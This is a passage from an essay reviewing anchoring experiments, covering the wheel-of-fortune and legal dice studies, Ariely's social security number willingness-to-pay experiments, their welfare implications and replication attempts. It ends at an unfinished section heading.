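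The same calculation works for the wheel of fortune. Nobody measured what the participants believed about the United Nations before the wheel stopped, so the table uses an assumed prior with a mean of 35 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. It shows how a Bayesian with these beliefs would respond to the wheel's two numbers, depending on how accurate she thought they were.

| Assumed error of the number (standard deviation) | w | Estimate after 10 | Estimate after 65 |
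| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.90 | 12.5 | 62.0 |
| 10 points | 0.69 | 17.7 | 55.8 |
| 20 points | 0.36 | 26.0 | 45.8 |
| 40 points | 0.12 | 31.9 | 38.7 |
| Number unrelated to the truth | 0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

The actual medians were 25 and 45, close to the row for an error of 20 points. The participants responded to the wheel roughly as they should have responded to a classmate who knew slightly less than they did. A different assumption about their prior uncertainty would change the 20-point figure, but an index of 0.36 always implies an error about 1.3 times as large as the person's own uncertainty. We could reproduce almost any pair of medians by choosing the prior mean and the noise freely, so the close match is not evidence that people reason this way.

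The correct weight for a number from a random wheel is zero, because the wheel's numbers do not cluster around the true value. The noise in the formula is error around that value, not the spread of the wheel's numbers. On a fair wheel marked from 0 to 100, this spread is about 29 points, and using it as the noise would wrongly give a weight of about 0.2.

A suspicious participant could have had a reason to move her estimate towards the number. Suppose that, after seeing it, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the experimenters chose it to be within about 5 points of the true answer, and a 60 per cent chance that the wheel was fair. The right weight to give the number is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second, or 0.36 on average. Tversky and Kahneman had rigged the wheel, but this reasoning requires a participant to suspect that they rigged it to land near the true answer.

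Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, use a similar rule with the roles reversed. In their model the anchor is the person's starting belief, which she thinks has some chance of being exactly right, and the evidence is whatever else she knows. If she has time to consider only one piece of that evidence, she stays near the anchor. Each update is correct, so the model shows how someone could reason well from a given starting point and still adjust too little, but it does not explain why a Bayesian would take a number spun on a wheel as her starting belief.

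### A prosecutor's demand from a pair of dice

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tried to make it clear that the number was random by having lawyers produce it themselves. Englich describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased* (2006). The participants were junior lawyers in Germany with some initial experience of criminal trials. They read the relevant passages of the penal code and an account of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time.

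The participants then rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months on probation. The participants compared this demand with the sentence they thought right, and then decided what sentence they would give as the judge.

Kahneman's book, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Thinking, Fast and Slow, by Daniel Kahneman* (2011), reports an average sentence of 8 months from judges who rolled a 9 and 5 months from those who rolled a 3. The anchoring index is about 0.5, at least as high as Kahneman's figure for the estate agents, even though the dice carried no information about the case.

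Kahneman describes the participants as judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench, which contradicts Englich's account. The description fits an earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler, published in 2001, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor in a rape case. Trial judges with that much experience gave sentences almost 8 months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when the student demanded 12.

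In a companion to the dice experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience sentenced the same shoplifter. They did not roll dice, but they read in the instructions that the prosecutor's demand had been randomly generated. They too gave longer sentences after a demand of nine months than after a demand of three.

All these experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists 52 participants for the dice experiment and 39 for its companion, with effects of 0.80 and 0.71 standard deviations. With 52 people, the margin of error around 0.80 runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. Two of the three experiments in the 2001 paper had fewer than 20 participants.

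After passing sentence, 79 per cent of the junior lawyers said that the number from the dice had not been relevant to their decision. If they were right, and the other 21 per cent simply adopted the number they had rolled, the average sentences in the two groups would have differed by about 1.3 months, which is 21 per cent of the six-month gap between the two numbers. The actual difference was about 3 months. So at least some of the people who called the number irrelevant must have been influenced by it, either without noticing or without admitting it, since lawyers know that dice should not affect a sentence. Englich suggests that even the 21 per cent may not have thought the number *should* count, and may only have realised afterwards that it had influenced them.

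A more charitable interpretation is possible because the case was fictitious. The researchers made up the woman's theft and used dice to set the prosecutor's demand, so both were part of the fiction. A participant who went along with the exercise may have asked herself what a judge should do when a prosecutor demands nine months, and judges normally take prosecutors seriously. She knew that no prosecutor had thought about the case, but the number still appeared on her questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand.

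The lawyers also had no single correct sentence to find. Their sentences ranged from one to twelve months on probation, and a lawyer who considers anything between four and nine months defensible makes no identifiable mistake by choosing eight. The problem appears only when we compare defendants. Two women who had committed the same theft would receive different sentences because of a roll of the dice, and neither judge could justify the difference.

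In a further experiment, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack looked for signs of selective accessibility by having legal experts roll the dice and then sort words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. The experts recognised incriminating words faster after a high demand than after a low one. This would explain how a number people consider irrelevant could still affect them, but the method resembles the word-recognition task with German cars, whose result Harris and colleagues could not replicate.

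### Twenty-nine studies of legal decisions

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of damages awards and sentences, with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. On average, judgements differed by 0.58 standard deviations between participants who saw an anchor and those who saw none, and by 0.91 between those who saw a high anchor and those who saw a low one. Studies with weak results appear to have gone unpublished, and a statistical correction for this reduced the two figures to 0.40 and 0.62.

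The researchers also classified each anchor by how relevant it was to the case. If people treat anchors as information, the relevant ones should have much larger effects.

| Studies with | Anchor compared with none | High anchor compared with low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant or inadmissible anchors | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Possibly relevant anchors, such as a party's demand | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Relevant anchors, such as awards in similar cases | 0.59 | 0.65 |
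| Lay participants | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Relevance made little difference, and none of the differences in the table was statistically reliable. The 0.65 for relevant anchors is based on only two effects. The "irrelevant" group combines a heckler's shout and an award on a television court show with figures from evidence that judges must legally disregard. Those figures can still be informative, so a judge who follows one breaks a rule of evidence but is not necessarily reasoning badly.

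Comparisons within a single study are more useful, because the cases and participants are alike. In a 2015 paper by Glöckner and Englich, the gap between high and low anchors was 1.49 standard deviations when the anchors were relevant and 0.74 when they were not. Reyna and colleagues compared meaningful with meaningless anchors in the same year and found gaps of 0.93 and 0.54. In both cases, the irrelevant or meaningless anchors had roughly half the effect of the others. But each of the four figures comes from only 44 people, and chance could explain these differences. In another experiment by Glöckner and Englich, irrelevant anchors worked as well as relevant ones.

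Legal caps on damages were among the strongest anchors, at 0.99 standard deviations, although this figure is based on only five effects. Englich cites experiments in which jurors who heard of a high cap awarded more than jurors who heard of none, even though a cap, taken literally, can only reduce awards. This resembles the responses to the statement that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet. The jurors may have taken the cap as a hint about what lawmakers consider a large award. That is a reasonable guess, but a cap meant for the worst injuries is a poor guide to the right award for a moderate one.

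Under the formula, experts should also give the same anchor less weight, because people who know more about a question have a smaller prior variance. The legal professionals did show slightly smaller effects than the lay participants. If the estate agents and the students trusted the listing price equally, their indices of 0.41 and 0.48 would mean that the agents were only about 13 per cent less uncertain about the house than the students.

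Confidence is a more direct measure of how uncertain people feel. In Englich's studies, lawyers experienced in criminal cases felt much surer of their sentences than those who were not, but the prosecutor's demand affected both groups about equally. Confidence did not correlate with the size of the effect. This counts against the idea that lawyers give a demand more weight when they are less certain. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's results, by contrast, more confident students had a lower anchoring index.

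Englich reports two further results that are hard to explain if lawyers treat demands as evidence. When the defence asked for one month before the prosecutor spoke, the sentence no longer depended on whether the prosecutor then demanded three months or nine, although the order of two pieces of evidence should not affect a Bayesian's conclusion. In the other experiment, the researchers varied the strength of the defence's arguments. The participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, but only the prosecutor's number changed the sentences they gave.

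In records of real trials, judges also give longer sentences when prosecutors demand longer ones. These records cannot show whether the demand itself affects the sentence, because prosecutors demand more in more serious cases, and judges would give longer sentences in those cases anyway.

### What people assume about a questioner's numbers

The idea that participants take an experimenter's number for a hint draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people expect one another to be informative and relevant in conversation. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that research participants bring the same expectation to an experimenter's questions. On this view, participants follow a rule that normally serves them well, and the experimenter breaks it by giving them an uninformative number.

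The argument is convincing for anchors given without explanation, such as the high and low figures in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. If it is correct, the effect should disappear when the number is random and shrink when the person who supplies it has no expertise.

The computer science student was used to test whether a demand needs to come from an expert to influence judges, and experienced judges still followed his demands. But the demands may still have been informative, because even a student without legal training has some sense of how serious a crime is, and 34 months is a possible sentence for rape.

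Other researchers used anchors that the questioner did not seem to choose. Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2000 that estimates followed anchors that participants got by rolling a loaded die. Russo and Schoemaker asked people whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe in 451 came before or after a date calculated from their own telephone number. Their estimates followed the calculated dates. A telephone number carries no information about Attila, but the researchers had decided how to turn the digits into a date, and people may have assumed that the result would at least be in the right period.

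In an online experiment on the value of goods, *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (Ioannidis, 2023) varied how much participants were told about the process that had determined the anchor. None of the experiments above did this. Ioannidis expected that participants who were told more would have less room to imagine that the number was informative, so the anchor would affect them less. Instead, it affected them more.

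This result is hard for the conversational argument to explain, though a defender could say that a long explanation of where a number came from makes the number seem important, since people don't usually describe in detail how they arrived at a figure that doesn't matter. The explanation may also have made participants pay more attention to the number, in which case the explanation's effect has nothing to do with inference. Both are guesses made after the result. If the argument can explain both a weaker and a stronger effect when people learn that a number is random, varying the explanation cannot test it.

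The results in Brzozowicz's *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* fit the argument better. In four laboratory experiments on what people would pay for a cosmetic product, the only anchor with an effect was the real price of a similar product, which a sensible shopper would consider. However, the effect was significant only when people valued the product hypothetically, so the lack of real payments may have mattered as well as the kind of anchor.

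For listing prices, treating the number as information could explain the whole effect. The agents' index is a plausible weight to give a real asking price, and the main evidence against this explanation is the agents' own denial that they used it. For random numbers, the explanation works only to the extent that participants doubted the numbers were random, which is difficult when they have just rolled the dice themselves. Frederick, Mochon and Danilowitz found that explicitly random anchors had less effect on factual estimates, and pooled experiments on prices suggest a similar pattern. In the legal studies, making an anchor irrelevant reduced its effect by between nothing and a half. Treating the number as information therefore probably explains a substantial part of ordinary anchoring, perhaps up to half in legal judgements, but very little of the dice's effect.

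## The social security number experiments: anchors and willingness to pay

In their 2003 paper on coherent arbitrariness, Ariely and colleagues tested whether numbers as arbitrary as the lawyers' dice rolls change what people will pay or accept for themselves, whereas the lawyers were deciding on somebody else's sentence. Economists usually assume that consumers know what they like, so such an effect would matter more to them than mistaken estimates about the United Nations.

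Johnson and Schkade had already studied how people value simple gambles in *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989). According to Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, they first asked people whether they would prefer a fixed sum to a gamble. That sum affected the "certainty equivalents" people then stated, meaning the sure payments they considered exactly as good as the gamble. An anchor higher than a gamble's largest prize is no sensible hint about what the gamble is worth, but Chapman and Johnson report that even anchors this high influenced people's selling prices in their own 1994 study.

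### Six products and two digits

In the first experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 55 students on an MBA course at MIT saw six products with brief descriptions and no prices. The average retail price was about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one.

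A random device determined whether the first or the second answer counted, and if it was the second, BDM decided the sale. Either answer could therefore cost a student real money, though nobody could buy more than one product. In a later summary, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) add that the students were reminded that the digits were random and conveyed no information.

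The table divides the students into fifths by their digits and gives the average price each fifth was willing to pay, in dollars.

| Product | Lowest digits | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest digits | Correlation with digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless keyboard | 16 | 27 | 29 | 35 | 56 | 0.52 |
| Cordless trackball | 9 | 12 | 13 | 21 | 26 | 0.42 |
| Average wine | 9 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 0.33 |
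| Rare wine | 12 | 22 | 18 | 25 | 38 | 0.33 |
| Design book | 13 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 21 | 0.42 |

Students with digits above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. If the digits were spread evenly, the anchors of the top and bottom fifths were about 80 dollars apart. Dividing the difference between the two groups' mean offers by this gap gives an anchoring index of about 0.5 for the keyboard and 0.14 for the chocolates. The correlations between digits and offers imply that the digits accounted for 10 to 27 per cent of the variation in offers.

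Each fifth contains only about eleven people, and for five of the six products the biggest jump is between the fourth group and the top one. Willingness to pay for the average wine, for example, stays between $9 and $15 in the first four groups, then reaches $28 in the top one. A few keen buyers who happened to have high digits could have made the effect look much larger than it is.

The students agreed much more on how the products ranked than on how much to pay for them. More than 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. But each student used the same two digits for all six products, so the anchor pushed their offers for both wines in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show whether students would still offer more for the rare wine if they first considered paying $10 for it and $90 for the average one.

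Students may also have been unsure what the products cost in shops. Even the top fifth offered an average of $33 per product, less than half the average retail price. Ariely and colleagues accepted that uncertainty about market or resale value could explain the result, so they turned to something that nobody can resell.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

The next experiments used a high-pitched scream played through headphones. The participants, nearly all MIT students, heard a sample and answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen again for a certain payment. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear noises of different lengths, this time for real money.

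In Experiment 2, some of the 132 participants first considered 10 cents, some considered 50 cents and the rest had no anchor. They then priced noises lasting 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The average price was 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor, 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 44 cents without an anchor, so only the 50-cent anchor had a clear effect.

The participants wanted more money for longer noises, asking for 28 cents for the shortest, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. Their prices fell somewhat after the first round, but the gap between the anchor groups did not shrink reliably over the nine trials. People in the high-anchor group priced themselves out of more trades, so they heard 2.8 noises and earned $1.53 on average, while those in the low-anchor group heard 4.5 and earned $2.16.

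A participant might have suspected that the noise could harm her hearing and taken the 50 cents as a hint about the size of the risk. In Experiment 3, the anchors therefore came from three digits of the social security numbers of 90 students, so that 678 became $6.78. The noises were also ten times as long, and the range of possible payments was ten times as high. Students with digits below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76.

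In 2003, Ariely and colleagues described the digits as the first three of the social security number, but in 2005 they described them as the last three. This matters because the first three digits then depended on where a person had applied for the number, so they could have been related to differences in background. The digits in the experiment ran up to 997. Since no valid social security number begins with a 9, they were probably the last three, which are effectively random.

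Experiment 4 replaced BDM with an auction. In groups of six to eight, 53 students wrote down the payment they wanted for each noise, and the experimenter put all the bids on a board. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that had considered 10 cents bid an average of 24, 38 and 67 cents for the three durations, while groups that had considered a dollar bid 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor ones.

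Bids within a group tended to converge over the nine rounds, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not reach a common price. This is weaker evidence about markets than it seems, because everyone in a group had considered the same anchor. If each group had included people with both anchors, the low-anchor sellers would have won most of the auctions and held the payment down. The students also saw one another's bids, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of eight groups than of 53 independent people.

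Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, calculate that high anchors raised average prices by roughly 50 per cent in Experiment 2 and 200 per cent in the auction. They also report that the data from Experiment 2 are lost. They thought the published statistical test could not be right, because its figure of 126 seemed to imply more people than the two anchor groups could have contained. But 126 is the correct figure if the original researchers estimated the spread of answers from all six experimental groups, which is common practice.

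In September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted another of Ariely's papers from this period, a 2002 article on deadlines written with Klaus Wertenbroch (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). The month before, in *An Update*, Ariely (2026) had acknowledged serious anomalies in the data and said that questions about them could not be resolved from the surviving records. The retraction is a reason to give independent repetitions more weight than the original figures, but it is not evidence against the noise experiments, because the retracted article reported different experiments and had a different co-author.

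### An arbitrary first choice and consistent later ones

In Ariely and colleagues' explanation, a buyer has a range of acceptable prices. She buys if the price is below the range and refuses if it is above. If the price falls inside the range, her preferences don't determine her answer, but she has to give one anyway. She then remembers that answer and treats it as a precedent.

In their example, a student whose number ends in 25 would find anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Suppose she says, for whatever reason, that she would buy the average bottle for $25. She then has to value it at $25 or more and the rare bottle at more still, so both prices end up in the upper part of their ranges. If her number had ended in 08, saying yes to the average wine would have committed her only to valuing it at $8 or more.

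This pattern is called coherent arbitrariness. The overall level of a person's prices depends on an arbitrary number, but the differences between those prices make sense. Ariely and colleagues make a claim about what happens after the first answer. They don't say how the number influences that answer, and they regard their account as compatible with several explanations of anchoring.

The effect of order in Experiment 3 supports that claim. Half the students priced the shortest noise first and half priced the longest first. Their first answers were fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600 seconds, although the second noise was six times as long. Students who started with the short noise then raised their prices, and asked for $7.15 for 600 seconds. Those who started with the long noise lowered theirs, and asked for only $2.01 for 100 seconds. The price of the same noise therefore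 depended on whether students priced it first or last.

Experiment 5 tested whether the first anchor has a special role. Each of 44 students priced three noises that sounded different but were about equally unpleasant. Before naming each price, they considered a new anchor. The anchors rose for some students and fell for others. The table shows the average prices in cents.

| Order of anchors | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
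| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 50, 90 cents | 33.5 | 43.5 | 45.3 |
| 90, 50, 10 cents | 72.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

By the third noise, both groups had considered the same three amounts. A Bayesian who treated the amounts as information would reach the same conclusion in either order. If she thought each amount was most informative about the noise it came with, the group that had just considered 90 cents should have asked for more. Instead, it asked for about 18 cents less than the group that had just considered 10 cents.

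The gap between the groups was 39 cents on the first noise. It was 20 cents on the second, when both groups considered 50 cents, and hardly changed on the third, when one group considered 90 cents and the other 10. An 80-cent difference between anchors had a big effect on people who had not yet named a price, but almost none on people who had already named two. Students may have realised by the third noise that the amounts were meaningless, since three similar noises had come with three very different amounts, but then they should have stopped trusting the first amount too.

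The students' yes-or-no answers suggest the same thing. On the first noise, 55 per cent said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73 per cent for 90 cents, a difference that chance could explain. On the third noise, the figures were 41 and 82 per cent. Students seem to have become better at judging an offer once they had prices of their own to compare it with.

### Orderly demand without fixed values

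Economists often test whether people have stable preferences by checking that their choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Choices that show coherent arbitrariness can also pass this test. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, however arbitrary her first choice was.

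Downward-sloping demand is no better evidence of underlying values. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that even consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will buy less of a product when its price rises. Suppose a shopper with no preference about wine has $60 and spends a random share of it on wine, averaging $30. At $10 a bottle she buys three bottles on average, and at $15 she buys two.

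An irrelevant question changed the students' prices, which violates the principle of invariance. An economist who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them, and could detect the violation only by comparing students who had considered different numbers.

People's preferences may also be transitive only among choices they see as similar. Suppose a high anchor leads a student to value a bottle of wine at $28, and a low anchor later leads her to value a box of chocolates at $20. If she would still choose the chocolates over the wine, she prefers the wine to $24, $24 to the chocolates, and the chocolates to the wine. Ariely and colleagues did not look for such cycles, but they suspected that people are consistent only within a narrow range of choices. Someone who prices one wine at $25 will almost surely price a better wine higher, but the anchor might not affect whether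 she would swap the better wine for something else.

### Whether only the price moved

The best evidence for stable preferences in these experiments comes from a ranking task at the end of Experiment 3. Students ranked eleven annoyances, including hearing 300 seconds of the noise again. On average the noise came second, after missing a bus by a few seconds and just ahead of buying spoiled milk. Students with high and low anchors did not differ reliably in where they put it, although they had asked for very different payments.

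This suggests that the students knew how bad the noise was and were unsure only how to express that in dollars. Chapman and Johnson review a similar result from their 1994 experiments, in which people said how much money, or how much additional life expectancy, they would demand for giving up various consumer items. An anchor in dollars changed the answers in dollars but not those in years of life.

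Kahneman and Knetsch found the same in a 1993 survey about cleaning up lakes. Toronto residents who had considered paying $25 thought the average resident would contribute $14, and those who had considered $200 thought $36. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100. They said 24 per cent after the $25 anchor and 29 per cent after the $200 anchor, which was not a reliable difference.

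However, the unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation between anchor and rank was about −0.10, but with only 90 students, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.11. If the most annoying event had rank 1 in this calculation, as it did in the published list, the negative correlation means that students with higher anchors ranked the noise as slightly more annoying. In Experiment 5, students chose between hearing the noise again and keeping a finger in a painfully tight vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72 per cent chose the noise, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Each group had 22 people, so the difference was only two students, which is too small to show whether the anchor mattered.

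Experiment 6 tested whether the effect depends on money. Ariely and colleagues gave 59 people in Berkeley a taste of a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and a sample of the noise. One group first said whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of the mixture or listen to the noise for one minute, and the other group chose between the same drink and three minutes of noise. Both groups then made a series of choices between drinks of different sizes and noises of different lengths, knowing that the experimenter would carry out one of the choices.

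People who had considered one minute of noise would endure up to 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds. Both groups would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink. So the pattern can occur without money, in a choice between two unpleasant experiences. It may still require a numerical scale, because someone who has just thought about three minutes might find 90 seconds short. But even if the anchor only changed how long a minute seemed, it still changed how much noise people agreed to endure.

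A first question can also influence whether people want something that is free. In their 2005 paper, Ariely and colleagues asked 75 Berkeley students whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and 71 others whether they would listen if they were paid $2. They then told everyone that the reading would be free. In the first group 35 per cent wanted to attend, compared with 8 per cent in the second. The students apparently took the first question as a sign of whether the reading would be enjoyable.

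Students could have taken the question as a hint about the quality of the reading. In a third experiment, 81 students therefore heard a sample of the poetry first. They also saw on a form that the last digit of their social security number, odd or even, determined which question they answered. The gap remained, as 49 per cent of those asked about paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9 per cent of those asked about being paid.

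The students also used that digit as the dollar amount in the question, and the amount itself had no effect on their valuations. This fits poorly with the 2003 results. The digits covered a range of only nine dollars, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that a random amount doesn't always act as an anchor, even when people consider it as a price.

Another possible objection is that the anchoring question in the noise experiments was hypothetical. People could answer it carelessly without consequence, and if they then stayed consistent with that answer, it would affect their later prices. The first experiment partly answers this objection, because its anchoring question could lead to a real purchase and the effect was still large. But the students in that experiment were pricing goods whose shop prices they may not have known. None of the six experiments combined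 a binding anchoring question with an experience that people had already sampled.

A binding question would not necessarily be a better test. *Experimental Design*, which describes a later set of anchoring experiments, argues that the hypothetical version is closer to life outside the laboratory. A supermarket label that reads "Normal price £9.95" beside a price of £6.95 can affect how shoppers see the offer without requiring them to make a separate decision about the £9.95.

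### What happens to welfare economics

Welfare economics uses people's choices to judge what makes them better off. If someone would pay $56 for a keyboard and gets it for $30, an economist counts a gain of $26. If she would pay only $16, the same purchase counts as a loss of $14. In the first experiment, the difference between those two valuations came mostly from the last two digits of people's social security numbers, and it is hard to see how those digits could change the benefit of owning a keyboard.

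Ariely and colleagues conclude that choices need not reveal "true" preferences, and that markets which give consumers what they choose need not maximise their welfare. The same problem affects surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods. They cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. In another study of household goods such as toilet paper, people who priced both a small and a large quantity distinguished between them 2.5 times as strongly as separate groups who each priced only one. People respond sensibly to differences they can see, which makes the amounts they state look better founded than they are.

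This conclusion depends on treating money prices as a measure of preference. Someone who trusts the annoyance rankings could reply that the students did have true preferences about the noise, and that the BDM procedure measured them badly. Even if that were true, it wouldn't help an economist who has only prices to work with.

Other economists have tried to avoid relying on true preferences. Sugden (2004), in *The Opportunity Criterion*, defends consumer sovereignty by arguing that opportunity and responsibility have moral value even when people's preferences are incoherent. On this view, a student who pays $40 for a keyboard has benefited from being free to buy it, even if different digits would have led her to refuse. The argument supports letting people trade, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether a lake is worth cleaning.

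Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to welfare and accept that it will sometimes give no answer. They call an anchor an "ancillary condition", meaning something that may affect a choice but that a planner should ignore when judging the outcome. One option counts as better than another only if the person would never choose the second when the first was available, whatever the anchor. They illustrate this with a person whose choices maximise

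U(y, z | d) = u(y) + d × v(z)

Here y is the money left for other things, z is the amount of the good, and d is the weight she gives the good. An anchor can move d between a lowest and a highest value, but for any fixed anchor her choices are consistent. By this criterion, a change makes her better off if it raises U at both the lowest and the highest d. If it raises U at one and lowers it at the other, the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better off.

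Suppose one student would pay at most $16 for the keyboard after a low number and $56 after a high one, like the averages for the bottom and top fifths. Buying it for $10 would make her better off and buying it for $60 would make her worse off, but nobody could say whether buying it for $30 would make her better or worse off. If anchors moved her maximum only between $34 and $36, the criterion would settle almost every case, and as the range shrank further, it would approach the standard criterion. How much of standard welfare economics this approach preserves depends on how far anchors move the prices people will pay.

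## Repeating the willingness-to-pay experiments

Two teams repeated the social security number experiment within a few years of each other, and they got opposite results.

### Wine in Sweden, keyboards in California

*Anchoring and cognitive ability* (Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2010) reproduced the effect. According to Yoon and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, 116 Swedish undergraduates priced six goods in kronor after considering two digits of their social security numbers. The digits affected their offers for five of the six goods. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered 2.7 times as much for a design book as the 20% with the lowest, and 2.1 times as much for Belgian chocolates, close to the ratios at MIT. The effect was weaker, but still present, among students with higher cognitive ability.

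Fudenberg and colleagues found almost no anchoring effect in four experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some students in a pilot study had worried about the privacy of their social security numbers, so in the main experiments each student pressed a key to make a spreadsheet generate a number from 0 to 99. In the first experiment, 79 students said whether they would sell each of six goods for that many dollars, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. The correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 at MIT. Only the correlation for a financial calculator was statistically significant, and one significant result in six tests could easily be due to chance.

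Another 78 students stated what they would pay, as in the original experiment. The published table of results appears to contain a copying error. The correlations for the first two goods, −0.047 and −0.022, and their p-values are identical to those for the first two goods in the selling experiment. At least one of these correlations looks wrong, because average offers for a class organiser rose from $3.25 in the lowest fifth to $4.81 in the highest. But this hardly affects the conclusion. The other four correlations all lie between −0.08 and −0.01, and Yoon and colleagues also found an effect of about zero when they reanalysed the raw data for all six goods.

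A third experiment left out the explanation of why honest answers are best under BDM, in case that explanation had made students unusually careful. The results barely changed.

The fourth used lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, and none of the correlations among 108 students exceeded 0.08. The students asked for an average of $47 for that lottery, close to its expected value of $50, so many of them probably had a better starting point than a random number. Chapman and Johnson had found a correlation of 0.45 for a gamble that was harder to value, which paid $287 with a probability of 17 per cent and $18.50 otherwise. That sale was hypothetical, so either the harder arithmetic or the lack of real money could explain the higher correlation.

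Fudenberg and colleagues still found signs of a real but small anchoring effect. In both experiments where students sold goods, those with the highest numbers asked for more on average than those with the lowest for all six goods. These twelve results are weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because each student priced all six goods, and a few students with high numbers who asked high prices for everything could have raised the average for every good.

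The anchors may also have been too high to matter. Students in the buying experiment offered $4.73 on average for a box of chocolates. A student who values the box at about that much learns no more about her valuation by refusing to pay $30 than by refusing to pay $90. Yoon and colleagues tested this idea by calculating what share of offers fell between $25 and $75 for each good in several experiments. Anchors had more effect on goods with a larger share of offers in that range, and the average share at UCLA was only 14 per cent. But it was only 21 per cent at MIT, where the effect was largest, so the range of the anchors can't explain much of the disagreement.

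### A p-value of 0.25

Maniadis and colleagues repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for 29 per cent more than those who had considered 10 cents, roughly half the original difference. The p-value was 0.25, meaning that if the anchors made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected to calling this a failure to replicate. (Simmons and Nelson had also worked on the bobcat experiment.) They calculated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that reached 0.64. If the interval is symmetrical, its lower end is about −0.12. The interval includes zero, so the replication does not establish that the anchor worked, but it also includes half a standard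 deviation, which would be an important effect. With so few people, the interval was too wide to rule out either possibility.

Simonsohn and colleagues overstate the agreement, though, when they describe the replication as entirely consistent with the original. The percentages are consistent, but the original effect was 0.94 standard deviations, well above the top of the replication's interval. The original estimate is uncertain too, but if its three anchor groups each had 44 people, the gap between 0.94 and the replication's 0.26 is larger than chance would usually produce. The replication is good evidence that the effect was smaller the second time, but poor evidence that there was no effect.

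The anchor's effect may have been smaller because the students asked for so little. Nearly half of their prices were 10 cents or less. A student whose price would fall from 6 cents to 3 under a low anchor might round both to 5, and prices near zero have little room to fall. The length of the noise, which ought to matter, also changed prices by fewer cents than in the original. The anchor's effect was about as large as before relative to the effect of length.

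Maniadis and colleagues also made a general argument for distrusting first results. The share of positive findings that are false depends on statistical power, on how plausible the idea was beforehand, and on how many teams are investigating it, as well as on the significance level.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive each time. With 80 per cent power, they get positive results for 80 of the true ideas and, by chance, 45 of the false ones, so 64 per cent of their positive findings are correct. With 30 per cent power, they get positive results for only 30 true ideas and the same 45 false ones, so 40 per cent are correct. If five teams test every idea with 30 per cent power and one positive result is enough for publication, about 83 true ideas and 204 false ones get published, so only 29 per cent of the published findings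 are correct.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters here depends on how likely the effect was to begin with. By 2003 psychologists had been finding large anchoring effects on factual estimates for almost thirty years, so the chance of an effect on prices was much higher than one in ten.

Simonsohn and colleagues also looked for signs of selective reporting in the original paper. If an effect does not exist and researchers publish only the results that are significant by chance, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with only one in five below 0.01. In the five original studies they examined, four p-values were below 0.01 and the fifth was below 0.02. This makes selective reporting an unlikely explanation for the results, but the test relies on the reported figures and can't show whether the underlying data are sound.

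### Cards and dice

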